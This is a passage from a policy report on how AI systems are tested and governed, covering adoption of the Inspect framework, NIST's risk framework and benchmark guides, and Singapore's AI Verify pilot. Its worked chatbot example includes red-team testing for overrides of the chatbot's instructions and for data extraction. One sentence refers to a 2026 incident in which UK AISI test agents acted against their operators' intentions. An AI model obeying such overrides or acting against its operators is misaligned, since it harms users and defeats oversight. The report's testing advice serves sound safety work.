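AISI reports that more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's main package, up from just over 50 in November 2024. This growth suggests that the project would survive if one engineer left. But the number of contributors is weak evidence of which companies use Inspect, because a firm can run it for years without contributing code, and contributors may not use it at work. Among the contributors who praised Inspect Evals in Arcadia's funding bid were a Harvard student interning at Amazon's cloud business and an engineer at the software company Cloudera. Both wrote that they enjoyed contributing, but neither mentioned using the tests at work.

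Download figures are a poor guide to how many people use Inspect, because many companies' automatic systems reinstall every library each time they run. One busy team can produce thousands of downloads, while a company that keeps its own copy may produce one. Stars on GitHub, the website that hosts the code, are closer to bookmarks than to evidence of use. None of these figures shows whether someone used Inspect for homework or for a test that delayed a product, or whether they ran a maths benchmark or a test of hacking ability.

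Model cards, the short documents that developers publish alongside their models, look more promising. A card that names Inspect is decent evidence of use, but a developer whose card doesn't may still have used it and listed its scores without the software, named lighteval instead, or kept its safety tests private. Application developers usually publish no model card because they have no model of their own to describe.

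Better model cards would help show who uses Inspect. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist on which developers of open-weight models would disclose whether they tested safety after further training, whether they compared the result with the original model, and how much effort it takes to bypass the safeguards. Reporting safety benchmark results would remain optional. If the checklist also had lines for the test software and for anything the developer changed because of a result, readers could at least learn something from a line left blank.

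Some of the necessary records are starting to appear. EvalEval, a project that keeps a shared record of evaluation results, lets developers submit their own scores and gives a check mark to developers who submit through their organisation's Hugging Face account. Researchers could use such records to count the organisations that ran each test. The records would still omit companies that prefer not to publish, and companies with embarrassing results have the most reason to withhold them.

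A simple first step would be to take a fixed list of developers outside the frontier group and note all the test software named in everything they published with their models in 2025 and 2026. The list could include Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, Sarvam in India, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China. This would give a minimum figure for the use of Inspect and a fair comparison with its competitors.

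Learning about release decisions would require a survey, which should sample developers rather than Inspect users so that it includes those who tried Inspect and gave up. UK AISI could randomly select 200 companies that published a fine-tuned model on Hugging Face in the past year, and ask each what it tested before release and what it changed afterwards. If, hypothetically, ten of them had used Inspect, the true share among such companies would probably be between 3% and 9%. Application developers would need a separate sample. The most useful answers would be specific and checkable, such as a filter that a company added in March after its model failed a particular test.

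## What does NIST's risk framework ask of a company, and do smaller firms follow it?

Inspect can run a test once a developer has decided what to test for. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) covers the decisions before and after the test: which risks a product carries, which of those risks are worth testing for, and who can stop the launch if the results are bad. It applies to any organisation that builds or uses AI, and it contains no software or test questions. A small firm can carry out the parts that matter to it in a few weeks of one employee's time, but nobody seems to have measured how many do.

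### The four functions

NIST divides the work into four functions. Under *Govern*, the company decides who is responsible for each AI system, how much risk it will accept, how it will check its suppliers and how it will retire a system safely. Under *Map*, it works out what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm, including through parts that other companies supplied. It should then know enough to decide whether to build the product.

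*Measure* means testing the system before launch and regularly afterwards. NIST wants some of the assessors to be people who did not build the system. In a firm of twelve, that might be the head of customer support. The company also writes down the risks it could not measure. *Manage* means acting on the results. The company can reduce a risk, avoid it, transfer it (to an insurer, for example) or accept it. It also prepares for problems after launch.

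The functions are divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each a result that the company should achieve. One subcategory under Manage, for example, is that the company can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. For a chatbot, the company could meet this with a setting that replaces the chatbot with a contact form, as long as someone on duty knows where to find the setting.

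NIST says that the framework is not a checklist and that companies may choose the parts that suit their resources. It acknowledges that small and medium-sized organisations may face different challenges from large ones, but the framework has no shorter list for them. Each company also sets its own risk tolerance, so two firms could both follow the framework, work through the same 72 subcategories and get the same test results, yet make opposite decisions about whether to launch.

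### The generative AI profile

In July 2024 NIST added a companion document for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The document, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), describes twelve risks. It shares its main title with the original framework, so people usually call it the generative AI profile, or NIST AI 600-1.

| Risk | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
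| CBRN information or capabilities | A model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | It states something false with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | It produces threats or encourages self-harm |
| Data privacy | It reveals personal information |
| Environmental impacts | Training and running it use a lot of energy |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | It works worse for some groups or languages |
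| Human-AI configuration | Users trust it too much or grow attached to it |
| Information integrity | People use it to spread disinformation |
| Information security | It helps hackers, or hackers attack it |
| Intellectual property | It copies protected work or exposes trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | It produces sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent |
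| Value chain and component integration | Another company's data or model brings in hidden faults |

The first risk and part of the information security risk concern severe harm. Most of the others are reliability problems or harms to individuals, which can be very serious for them.

The profile then suggests more than 200 actions, sorted by the framework's subcategories. They vary widely in how much work they take. One reads: "Verify fine-tuning does not compromise safety and security controls." The five-person firm in the earlier example did roughly this when it compared refusals before and after training, which took 21 hours. Another action is to "review and verify sources and citations" in the system's output. If a chatbot cites a shop's returns policy, someone has to open the cited page and check that it supports the answer. At two minutes each, checking 100 answers takes more than three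 hours.

A third action is to "devise a plan to halt development or deployment" of a system whose risk is unacceptable. An employee could write such a plan in an hour. Agreeing on which test result would trigger it is harder, and the company has to do so before testing, because after a bad result someone will have a reason to launch anyway.

A small firm can ignore much of the list. NIST wrote it with a public working group that focused on governance, testing before launch, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (records of where a piece of content came from and who changed it). Many of the actions therefore concern tools such as watermarks and digital signatures. These matter to a company that generates photographs or news videos, but very little to one whose chatbot answers questions about deliveries.

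### A firm of twelve with a chatbot

Suppose a twelve-person firm sells a customer-service chatbot to online shops. The chatbot runs on a model from a large supplier, reads each shop's policies and can look up orders, but cannot issue refunds. The firm's main risks are false answers, leaks of customer data, attackers who override the chatbot's instructions, customers who think they are talking to a person, and changes the supplier makes to the model.

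The firm picks eleven of the profile's actions and groups them into six jobs plus monthly monitoring. The hours in the table are illustrative estimates for a firm that has competent engineers but has never done this before.

| Job | What the firm does | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Reads the profile and chooses the actions | 8 |
| Limits | Writes down what the chatbot may do and which questions it must refuse or pass to a person | 6 |
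| Accuracy | Compares 150 answers with the shops' real policies and orders | 16 |
| Attacks | Tries to extract other customers' data and to override the chatbot's instructions | 12 |
| Supplier | Reads the contract, sends questions and looks at one alternative | 10 |
| Customers | Tells them that they are talking to an AI system and how to complain or reach a person | 4 |
| Failures | Writes a one-page plan for incidents and tries out the off switch | 6 |
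| **Total** | | **62** |

Monitoring takes another five hours a month, mostly for reading a sample of conversations and repeating the tests when the supplier changes the model. This brings the first-year total to 122 hours, or about three weeks of one employee's time, which costs $9,760 at the $80 an hour assumed in the earlier example. If the firm instead attempted 200 actions at only three hours each, it would need 600 hours, and most of the extra work would be irrelevant to shops.

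The accuracy test is the most likely to be worth the effort. Suppose the chatbot gets nine of the 150 answers wrong, and six of those concern returns of sale items. An employee finds that one shop's help page allows such returns but its terms of sale forbid them. The firm tells the shop, sets the chatbot to pass these questions to a person until the shop corrects its pages, and runs the test again. By then the firm has carried out the framework's Map, Measure and Manage functions without needing to know those terms.

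The firm cannot learn everything it needs from its own tests. NIST advises companies to check their suppliers and to look for contract terms on liability, incidents and the use of data. For this firm, the advice comes down to six questions:

- Which exact version of the model will the chatbot use, and how much warning will the supplier give before it changes or withdraws that version?
- Does the supplier keep the conversations or train on them?
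- How soon will it report a security breach or another serious incident?
- Which tests for hidden instructions and harmful requests has it run on this version, and were its filters switched on?
- Which safeguards does the firm have to switch on for itself?
- Who pays if the model causes a loss?

The supplier is often in the best position to answer, according to Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit. She said in GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) that developers may not know every use of their systems, but probably know how to measure them better than many of the companies that deploy them.

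The answers can be hard to get. NIST also suggests a contract clause that lets the customer evaluate the supplier's processes. A bank might get one, but a firm of twelve people almost certainly won't, and will have to accept the standard terms or go elsewhere. Larger organisations have trouble too. A NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, attended by more than 400 people from government, industry and elsewhere, found that contracts needed stronger terms on incident notices and suppliers' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

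Standard public documents from AI suppliers would help small customers more than a right to negotiate that they can't use. NIST published draft templates for such documents in July 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026). If suppliers filled them in, a small firm could read most of the answers in an afternoon and compare suppliers on the same points.

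### Do smaller firms follow it?

There appears to be no sound figure for how many small firms use NIST's framework. The nearest is from a survey of mid-sized American companies by RSM, an accounting and consulting firm, in the first quarter of 2026. In *Accelerating AI governance* (2026), 35% of respondents said they used AI governance frameworks. That figure covers all such frameworks, including those from Microsoft and the standards body ISO, so at most 35% of respondents used NIST's if they answered accurately.

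RSM's figure would be a poor guide to a twelve-person firm even if it were much lower. Mid-sized companies usually have lawyers, compliance staff and an IT department, and most use AI without selling it. RSM's article omits the number of respondents and the wording of the question. A manager who once downloaded the AI RMF could honestly give the same answer as one who cancelled a product because of it. RSM also sells governance services, so it has an interest in showing companies that they have work to do.

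More encouragingly, 46% of the companies in the same survey said they monitored and audited how their AI systems performed, and 44% said they had settled who makes decisions about AI. NIST asks for both practices, and both were more common than using a framework. Some companies are evidently doing parts of the AI RMF without using it, which makes sense, since a firm can see without federal guidance that someone should be responsible for its AI.

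Official statistics don't show how many smaller firms follow NIST's framework. The US Census Bureau asks businesses about their use of AI, and *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy, Breaux and Khatiwoda, 2026) describes additional questions on staff training, changes in how people work, new investment and reasons for not using AI. It does not list risk frameworks among the topics. Adding a question about them would give a figure by firm size from a far better source than a consultancy.

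The wording of the question would matter a great deal. Asking whether a business has heard of the AI RMF measures only awareness, while asking whether it follows the framework measures claimed alignment, which is at best what RSM's figure measures. To measure documented practice, a researcher would have to ask for dated evidence, such as a test result or a decision to delay a launch.

### Why follow a voluntary text?

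A small supplier is most likely to follow the AI RMF because a customer expects it to. NIST tells companies to assess the firms that sell them AI, so the framework spreads down the supply chain by design. If a large retailer follows that advice, the twelve-person firm will receive a questionnaire about its chatbot. The firm will find it easier to answer if it has kept records under the same headings. Government agencies can write similar demands into their purchasing. How often small suppliers face either kind of demand is unknown.

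Banks may press their suppliers hardest to follow the framework, since they already have to control the risks of the models they use. Market Realist's *AI Is Becoming a Bank Risk-Control Problem, Not Just a Tech Experiment* reports that the US Treasury released a version of the AI RMF for financial institutions in February 2026. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page says that a profile for operators of critical infrastructure is also coming. A small firm that wants to sell to a bank or a power company therefore has more reason to learn the framework than one that sells to shops.

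Insurers could have a similar effect by asking about an applicant's tests and incident plans before covering losses from AI, but there is little public evidence that they ask for NIST's framework by name or charge less to firms that use it.

A few state laws give companies a more direct benefit for following the framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, mostly forbids deliberate abuses, such as building an AI system to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. If it discovers the violation through testing, it has a defence without following any framework. An honest company selling a chatbot for shops is unlikely to need either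 defence.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which dealt with systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, went further by offering a defence to companies that found and corrected a violation themselves and complied with the AI RMF or an equivalent. Many businesses with fewer than 50 employees that used such systems but did not develop them did not have to run a risk management programme. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026 to leave time for changes, so a firm should check the current statute before spending money to qualify for the defence. NIST is also revising the framework, partly on White House instructions, and this can change the requirements for a defence tied to the latest version.

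### Paperwork and safer products

Critics object that a company can follow all this guidance and produce many documents without changing its product. The text partly supports this objection. About half of the 72 subcategories call for the company to document something. None sets a score that a system must reach, and because the company chooses its own risk tolerance, it can always record that a risk was acceptable. The profile even allows a company to record that it did not measure a risk because it lacked the resources, so a small firm could comply on that point without running a test.

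Defenders of the framework can reply that written records make some mistakes harder. An engineer who has to write down what the chatbot must never do will probably notice if nobody has tested for it. If that engineer leaves, a colleague can repeat the test. A written launch threshold is also harder for the firm to abandon quietly. NIST also calls for tests, a decision on whether to go ahead and a working way to switch the system off, none of which a company can do with documents alone.

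The reply is reasonable, but it describes how the framework could help, and evidence that it does is missing. NIST left it to future work to evaluate the framework's effectiveness, including how to measure whether AI systems become more trustworthy. It also conceded that using the framework would not alone give an organisation the right incentives. The critics seem right about a firm that starts with the documents because a customer wants to see them. A firm that starts with the 150 questions and writes down what it changed gets most of the benefit, though it would get much of that from any other sensible list.

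### How far it bears on severe risk

NIST's one strict instruction on severe risks is that a company should safely stop development and deployment if catastrophic risks are present, until it can manage them. The framework does not explain how a company would know when to stop. The profile suggests that, before building a highly capable model, a developer plan how to test whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks. It also suggests involving national security professionals, testing whether users can get round the safeguards, and protecting employees who report dangers.

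This is sound advice for a company like Z.ai, but it mainly covers which tests to have, and the company must find or build them itself. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method, published that August, for organisations that want to design their own tests, but they would still need experts to judge the answers. The firm of twelve has less to do. It can send its chatbot a few dozen openly malicious requests to confirm that the supplier's refusals still work, and rely on the supplier for the rest.

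The profile is also becoming outdated. NIST wrote in July 2024 that, in recent studies, language models had given little more help than a search engine with planning biological attacks. The profile left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems, and its twelve risks do not include a model acting against its operators' intentions. That risk is no longer speculative after the 2026 incident with UK AISI's own test agents, and a company that worked through only the twelve could miss it.

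NIST started a guide to severe misuse, NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, for developers of general models that could do serious harm as well as good. It covers predicting how people might misuse a model, protecting the weights from theft, measuring the risk, and making sure safeguards are adequate before release. NIST published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The second draft added material on open-weight models and on the other companies in the supply chain. The guide comes closer than any other NIST guidance to what a non-frontier company needs before it publishes the weights of a powerful model.

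NIST does not appear to have finished AI 800-1. When it presented CAISI's guidelines to an advisory committee in March 2026, it listed AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4 and announced future guidelines on agent security, but did not mention 800-1. This doesn't prove that NIST has dropped the draft. Developers can still use the second draft, but it predates GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. A customer or a court also has less reason to expect a company to follow a draft than a finished guide.

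## How do official guides say a model should be tested?

NIST's risk framework recommends that companies test their AI systems but lets them choose the method. In January 2026, CAISI published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to testing with automated benchmarks, which a computer can both run and score. Most of the tests in Inspect are of this kind.

According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI wrote the draft mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI. CAISI drew on its work with leading American companies on frontier models, but it also thought automated benchmarks might be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. It took comments until 31 March. In July the International Network, or NAAIMES, still linked to the January draft in its guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*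 (2026). NIST does not appear to have published a final version since.

### From the objective to the report

The twelve-person firm in the earlier example, whose chatbot serves online shops, receives a supplier's offer of a newer, more expensive model. The firm wants to know whether the model would give customers better answers.

CAISI first advises testers to write down what the test should measure and how they will use the result, according to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026). For example, the firm might decide to pay for the new model if it answers questions about shop policies correctly at least three percentage points more often than the old one. "Find out which model is better" is too vague, because the firm could read almost any result as a reason to buy.

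The objective also determines whether an average is the right measure. An average suits the chatbot, since one wrong answer about a delivery does little harm. But it can hide a severe risk, such as Kimi K3's success in one of ten simulated attacks. CAISI treats tests of worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

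Next the firm chooses a benchmark. One public candidate is τ-bench, which tests agents on simulated customer service. CAISI wants testers to record what a benchmark measures, and whether that is what they care about or only a stand-in for it. For this firm τ-bench is a stand-in, because its customers and policies are invented. A model may also have seen some of the answers in training, and the Princeton researchers found errors in the benchmark's marking. The firm would learn more from 200 real questions from its own logs. Automated marking is much better suited to questions with a stable, verifiable answer, such as whether a customer may return sale shoes after 20 days, than to judgements of tone.

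The firm then fixes the settings, including the wording of the instructions, how long the model may reason, how many times it answers each question and, for an agent, its tools, its budget and when it must stop. CAISI's aims of comparing models fairly and predicting real use can conflict here, because identical instructions make the comparison fair, but in real use the firm would adapt them to the new model. Since the firm wants to predict real use, it should adapt the instructions for both models, using questions outside the 200. It should also test at the reasoning level it would pay for in daily use, because more reasoning can raise both the score and the cost. Internet access needs particular care, because a model that can search the web may look up the answers.

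A short trial run should come before the full test, and someone should read the replies. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil-rights group, tried NIST's draft guidance on models that recommend homes to buyers, to see whether they steered people by race. According to NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), automatic scoring missed invented facts and faults in the prompt template, which staff found only by checking the raw data by hand. NFHA also warned that a supplier may withdraw the model that scores the answers, which breaks the test. A firm that keeps a hundred answers scored by people can use them to check a replacement.

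For the last stage, analysis and reporting, CAISI recommends reporting the uncertainty with the score and claiming no more than the test supports. It also suggests that testers consider sharing results question by question, and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. According to AISI, Canada's AI safety institute has argued for openness about aims and methods but would withhold dangerous questions and details of working jailbreaks. The chatbot firm has no such material to withhold, so it could report that, with web access off, the new model correctly answered 84% of 200 questions from the firm's July logs and the old model 80%. It should add how much of the four-point gap could be due to chance.

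### How much of the gap is luck?

Suppose first that each model answered its own random sample of 200 questions. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so if a model gets 80% right, the standard deviation of its scores is √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.4. Dividing by the square root of 200 gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives the usual 95% confidence interval, 5.5 points either side of the model's score. If many testers each drew their own 200 questions and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true rate of correct answers.

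The interval for the model at 84% is 5.1 points either way. To get the interval for the difference between the models, the firm squares the two standard errors, adds them, takes the square root and multiplies by 1.96, which gives 7.5 points either way. The new model could therefore be anywhere from 3.5 points worse to 11.5 points better, so the firm can't tell whether it meets the three-point threshold. The firm also can't conclude that the models are equally good, a mistake EdgeRunner came close to making with GPT-5. With about 700 questions per model, the interval would shrink to four points either way. The firm would need about 1,400 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real four-point gap.

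It can measure the difference much more precisely, with no extra testing, by giving both models the same 200 questions. Some questions are hard for every model, and with separate samples one model may get more of them by chance. Using the same questions removes that source of luck. Questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, no longer affect the difference, so the interval depends on how often the two disagreed. In each row below, the old model scores 80% and the new one 84%.

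| Only the new model was right | Only the old model was right | Gap in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 34 questions | 26 questions | 4 ± 7.6 |
| 24 | 16 | 4 ± 6.2 |
| 14 | 6 | 4 ± 4.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 ± 3.3 |

In the first row, the two models' mistakes are almost unrelated, so testing both on the same questions has no benefit. In the last row, the models agree on 188 questions and the new one is right on ten of the other twelve, which is fairly good evidence that it is better. But the true gap could be under one point, so the firm still doesn't know whether the new model clears its threshold. Two models from the same supplier will often make similar mistakes, so using the same questions is likely to help most when a firm compares an old version with a new one, or an original model with its own tuned copy.

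A firm that compares many models and quotes the winner's score tends to overstate that model's true rate. If ten models all had a true rate of 80% and each answered its own 200 questions, the best score would average a little over 84%, and the difference would be due to chance.

The standard formula also fails when a model makes no mistakes. If a model refuses all 200 harmful requests, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, which implies that the safeguard is perfect. But a model that complies with 1.5% of such requests would refuse all 200 about one time in twenty. That uncertainty hardly matters to a shop, but it matters when an attacker can ask for attack code a thousand times.

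### What AI 800-3 adds

CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory published a companion report on statistics, AI 800-3, in February 2026. Its central distinction, which NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* explains, is between two meanings of accuracy. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all the similar questions the tester might have asked. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy.

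A firm that reruns the same 200 questions after every update to check whether anything broke needs benchmark accuracy. If the model gives the same answers every time, that figure has no uncertainty, and the 5.5 points above would be far too wide a margin. A firm choosing between models usually needs generalized accuracy, with its wider interval, because customers will ask questions outside the list.

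Counting repeated replies to the same request as separate requests can make a safety result look twice as precise as it is. The five-person security firm's tuned model gave five replies to each of 200 harmful requests and refused in 92% of the 1,000 replies. If the firm treated these as 1,000 separate requests, its confidence interval would be 1.7 points either way. But 70 of the 80 failures came from 14 requests. The firm should average the five replies to each request, then calculate the interval from the 200 averages. If the other ten failures came from ten different requests, the interval is 3.6 points either way.

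NIST also demonstrates a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model. It estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together, and separates variation between questions from a model's inconsistency on the same question. NIST applied it to the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. A group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of table-reading puzzles and a set of logical fallacy puzzles. Compared with the fallacy set, the models were more consistent when they repeated a table question, but their results varied more between table questions. A tester with money for more runs should therefore add new questions to the table set, while repeating existing questions would be more worthwhile for the fallacy set.

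The method often gives narrower intervals, but it relies on more assumptions, which someone has to check against the data. A firm with two models and no statistician can skip the method and still use one of NIST's findings. On a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. An employee who picks a few "hard" questions to save time may therefore pick ones that are easy for the model.

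### Tests that need people

A benchmark score does not measure *uplift*, researchers' term for how much more people can do with a model than without it, for instance using only an internet search instead.

On 24 November 2026 CAISSI, as the centre was by then called, released a draft on the subject, NIST SP 2400-801. NIST announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, which is now also part of the centre's name. Comments are open until 22 February 2027, and NIST may change the text after that.

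An uplift study is usually a randomised trial. Researchers give everyone the same task, let a randomly chosen half use the model, and compare how many people in each half succeed. The arithmetic is the same as for the two chatbot models, but each data point is a person. If 20% succeed without the model and 30% with it, a study needs about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $100 each, the participants alone would cost $58,000, compared with about $16 for the computing in the security firm's refusal test. For dangerous subjects, the researchers also have to design a harmless substitute for the real task and find experts to mark the attempts. A small developer worried about biological weapons can't do this alone. It could run a smaller trial to test reliability, for example by giving half of a shop's support staff an assistant for a week and comparing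 how many complaints each half resolves.

### What a small team should take from the guides

The most valuable steps are among the easiest. Writing down the objective and the threshold takes about an hour. Asking both models the same questions adds no work, and keeping the settings and logs adds very little if the firm uses Inspect. A simple comparison doesn't need a statistics specialist either. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a free tool that takes a spreadsheet with a row for each question, model and score. The user runs it with four lines of Python or one typed command, and it calculates the intervals, widens them when the user compares several models, and marks statistical ties.

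The tool can also correct for an automatic grader's mistakes, using a sample of answers marked by people. Suppose the grader passes 84% of the answers, and staff re-mark a random 100 and find that it wrongly passed five and wrongly failed two. The corrected estimate is 81%, with a wider interval because the correction rests on only 100 answers. This correction could remove most of the new model's apparent lead, so time is better spent on marking than on a more sophisticated formula.

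The Princeton researchers want CAISI to ask for more testing. In over 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, they found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy, though they call the findings preliminary. Agents often gave different results on the same task, and a harmless change of wording could make them fail. The researchers recommend running every task several times (they used five), rewording the instructions, introducing faults such as a failed connection, and asking the agent how confident it is. A small team should adopt the first two, which mostly require extra computing time. An agent that fails different tasks on each run is much harder to make safe than one that always fails the same tasks, because the firm can fix or work around predictable failures. Introducing realistic faults takes more engineering and can wait until the agent is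 allowed to do something costly, such as issue refunds.

NFHA and the 17 groups that signed its letter want testers in fields such as housing and lending to check explicitly for discrimination, and they want NIST to recommend what to do when a test uncovers harm. In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), the Box Commons, a group that favours independent checks on AI agents, praised the advice on agents but found nothing on how often to repeat a test or how to explain results to readers without technical training. The chatbot firm's plan already covers repeat testing, because the firm will retest whenever the supplier changes the model.

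None of these commenters is a small developer. CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments, so outsiders can see only the ones their writers posted and cannot tell whether any small firm replied.

The biggest omission for such a firm is an order of priority for the testing steps. In July the Network still considered this an open question for evaluators with few resources. Its French member, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), has given the most practical answer so far. It advises evaluators to settle which decision the test will inform, run a light test for signs of a problem, go deeper only if they find any, and state the limits of the work in the report.

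This is good advice for the chatbot. Thirty questions give an interval of about 14 points either way, enough to rule out a model that gets half of them wrong. If both models do well, the firm can decide whether a gap of a few points justifies a longer test. The approach is riskier for dangerous abilities, because a light test that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the ability is absent. An agent that could complete an attack in a quarter of its attempts would still fail every attempt in about one in eighteen tests of ten attempts each.

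## What does Singapore do for companies that build on other firms' models?

A firm that follows NIST's draft guide still has to run its own tests, whereas Singapore's government also introduces firms to specialists who can do the testing. IMDA, the government's digital and media agency, does this through a non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. Both concentrate on application developers, and their programme suits small developers better than the British and American offerings do, though it has reached few of them so far. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications, and those tests had little to do with severe risk.

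### Testing the finished application

A shop's chatbot combines a language model with written instructions, a search step that fetches the shop's policies, a connection to the order system and perhaps some filters. The model may read a returns policy correctly and still give a wrong answer because the search step fetched last year's version, a fault that wouldn't show up in the model's benchmark scores.

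How many errors a company can accept also depends on what the application is for. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) contrasts healthcare, where an invented fact may be intolerable, with an employee helpdesk. The foundation argues that most work on AI testing has focused on model safety, and that attention should shift to the reliability of the applications companies build with those models.

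Singapore's first testing framework, AI Verify, came out in 2022 for older kinds of AI and checks a system against 11 governance principles. IMDA extended it to generative AI in 2025. According to the AI Verify Foundation, IMDA has also worked with NIST to produce tables that match the framework's headings to those of NIST's AI RMF and generative AI profile. A firm that keeps its records in Singapore's format can use these tables to answer an American customer's questions about NIST's framework with less paperwork, though the tables don't add any tests.

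### The Starter Kit and Moonshot

The 2025 draft of IMDA's Starter Kit, its voluntary testing guide, covered four risks. A shop's chatbot shows *hallucination* if it invents a refund policy, and produces *undesirable content* if it insults a customer or gives dangerous advice. Telling one customer where another lives is *data disclosure*. Obeying a user who types that all earlier instructions are cancelled shows *vulnerability to adversarial prompts*. The final version, released in January 2026, covers five risks, according to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026).

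A company first decides which risks matter for its application and sets a threshold for each. A threshold can be a *hard gate*, meaning a single failure is enough to rate the risk as high. The chatbot firm might accept wrong answers to three in 100 questions about delivery times but put a hard gate on revealing addresses.

Moonshot is free software that accompanies the kit. A developer connects it to a model or an application, runs ready-made benchmarks or adversarial prompts, and reads the scores. It tests for some of the four risks better than others. Generic adversarial prompts can show whether a chatbot will swear or abandon its instructions, but no ready-made benchmark covers one shop's returns policy, so the firm has to write its own questions and correct answers for that.

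### The pilot of 2025

IMDA and the foundation started the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to learn how companies could test real applications. They set five rules:

- The application had to use a language model, or a model that also handles images or sound.
- It had to be in use or heading for launch, which excluded experiments.
- The test had to examine how the application behaved, rather than whether the company had followed its procedures.
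- It had to cover the application and not just the model underneath.
- An organisation that had neither built nor deployed the application had to run it.

By May, 17 organisations had put an application through such a test, with help from 16 specialist firms. Some pairs had found each other, and the foundation had matched the rest. The bank Standard Chartered tested a tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients, and Checkmate tested a service that tells people whether a message is a scam. Twelve of the applications were for employees and five were for the public.

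Accuracy was a concern in 15 of the 17, but security and data disclosure in only three each. Most testers used a few hundred test cases. Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, though a few needed hundreds of hours.

Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Even the hospital with years of patient records needed experts to add the correct answers before anyone could use the records for automatic tests. Other organisations had no such records and asked a model to generate realistic questions from their documents.

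The pairs also found that a standard measure may not mean what its name suggests. Some tools score an answer's "faithfulness" to the company's documents. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that the shop delivers on Sundays, but the shop's policy doesn't mention Sundays. The answer passes if "faithful" means that the policy doesn't contradict it, and fails if the policy has to support it. A firm that picks a measure without checking its definition could approve a chatbot that makes things up.

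Almost all the testers used a language model to mark at least some answers, usually after people had checked its marking. The foundation concluded that testing needs experts in the subject at every stage, from choosing the risks to interpreting the results. An outside tester can supply knowledge of AI, but the firm has to supply people who know its business, including details such as its returns policy.

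### From a colonoscopy report to a test result

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital, brought an application that summarises reports on colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. The application uses a version of Anthropic's Claude. It reads a doctor's report and the laboratory's findings, picks out eight facts, such as the number and size of any growths, and recommends follow-up according to an American medical guideline. If it gets a fact wrong, a patient could have the next examination too late.

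The hospital had been scoring the summaries with a popular open-source tool but wasn't sure the scores were reliable. Such a tool may treat every statement in a summary as equally important, so a summary with the wrong number of growths could still score well. The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how the consulting firm SoftServe replaced the single score with two tests. The first compared each of the eight facts with the answer medical experts had recorded, and the second compared the final recommendation with the experts'.

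SoftServe used ordinary Python scripts instead of an AI judge, because scripts can compare two numbers or two labels. Other scripts checked for contradictions, such as a summary that recorded no adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) but gave a size for the largest one. The hospital and SoftServe used about 100 anonymised reports, or roughly 800 facts. They spent about 30 hours on the test, and the fees for using the model were minimal.

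The scores are confidential, but the pair published some general findings. Sometimes the application got a fact wrong and still made the right recommendation, because different facts can lead to the same recommendation. Testing only the recommendation would have missed these errors, which could harm a later patient. Extracting the facts one at a time also appeared to be much more accurate than extracting all eight at once. SoftServe's test scripts lacked some of the guideline's rarer cases.

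The sample was too small to show that the application was safe to use unchecked. Even if it had made no mistakes in 100 reports, its true error rate could have been as high as 3%. The pair mentioned using 1,000 reports in a future test. That would lower the limit to 0.3%, but experts would have to label 900 more reports.

The pair suggested changes, such as showing the source sentence for each fact so that a doctor can check it quickly. The case study does not report that the hospital made these changes. The application ran on a shared government platform that could not run the new checks automatically, so running them routinely would have required either substantial engineering or extra steps for users.

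### Who uses Moonshot?

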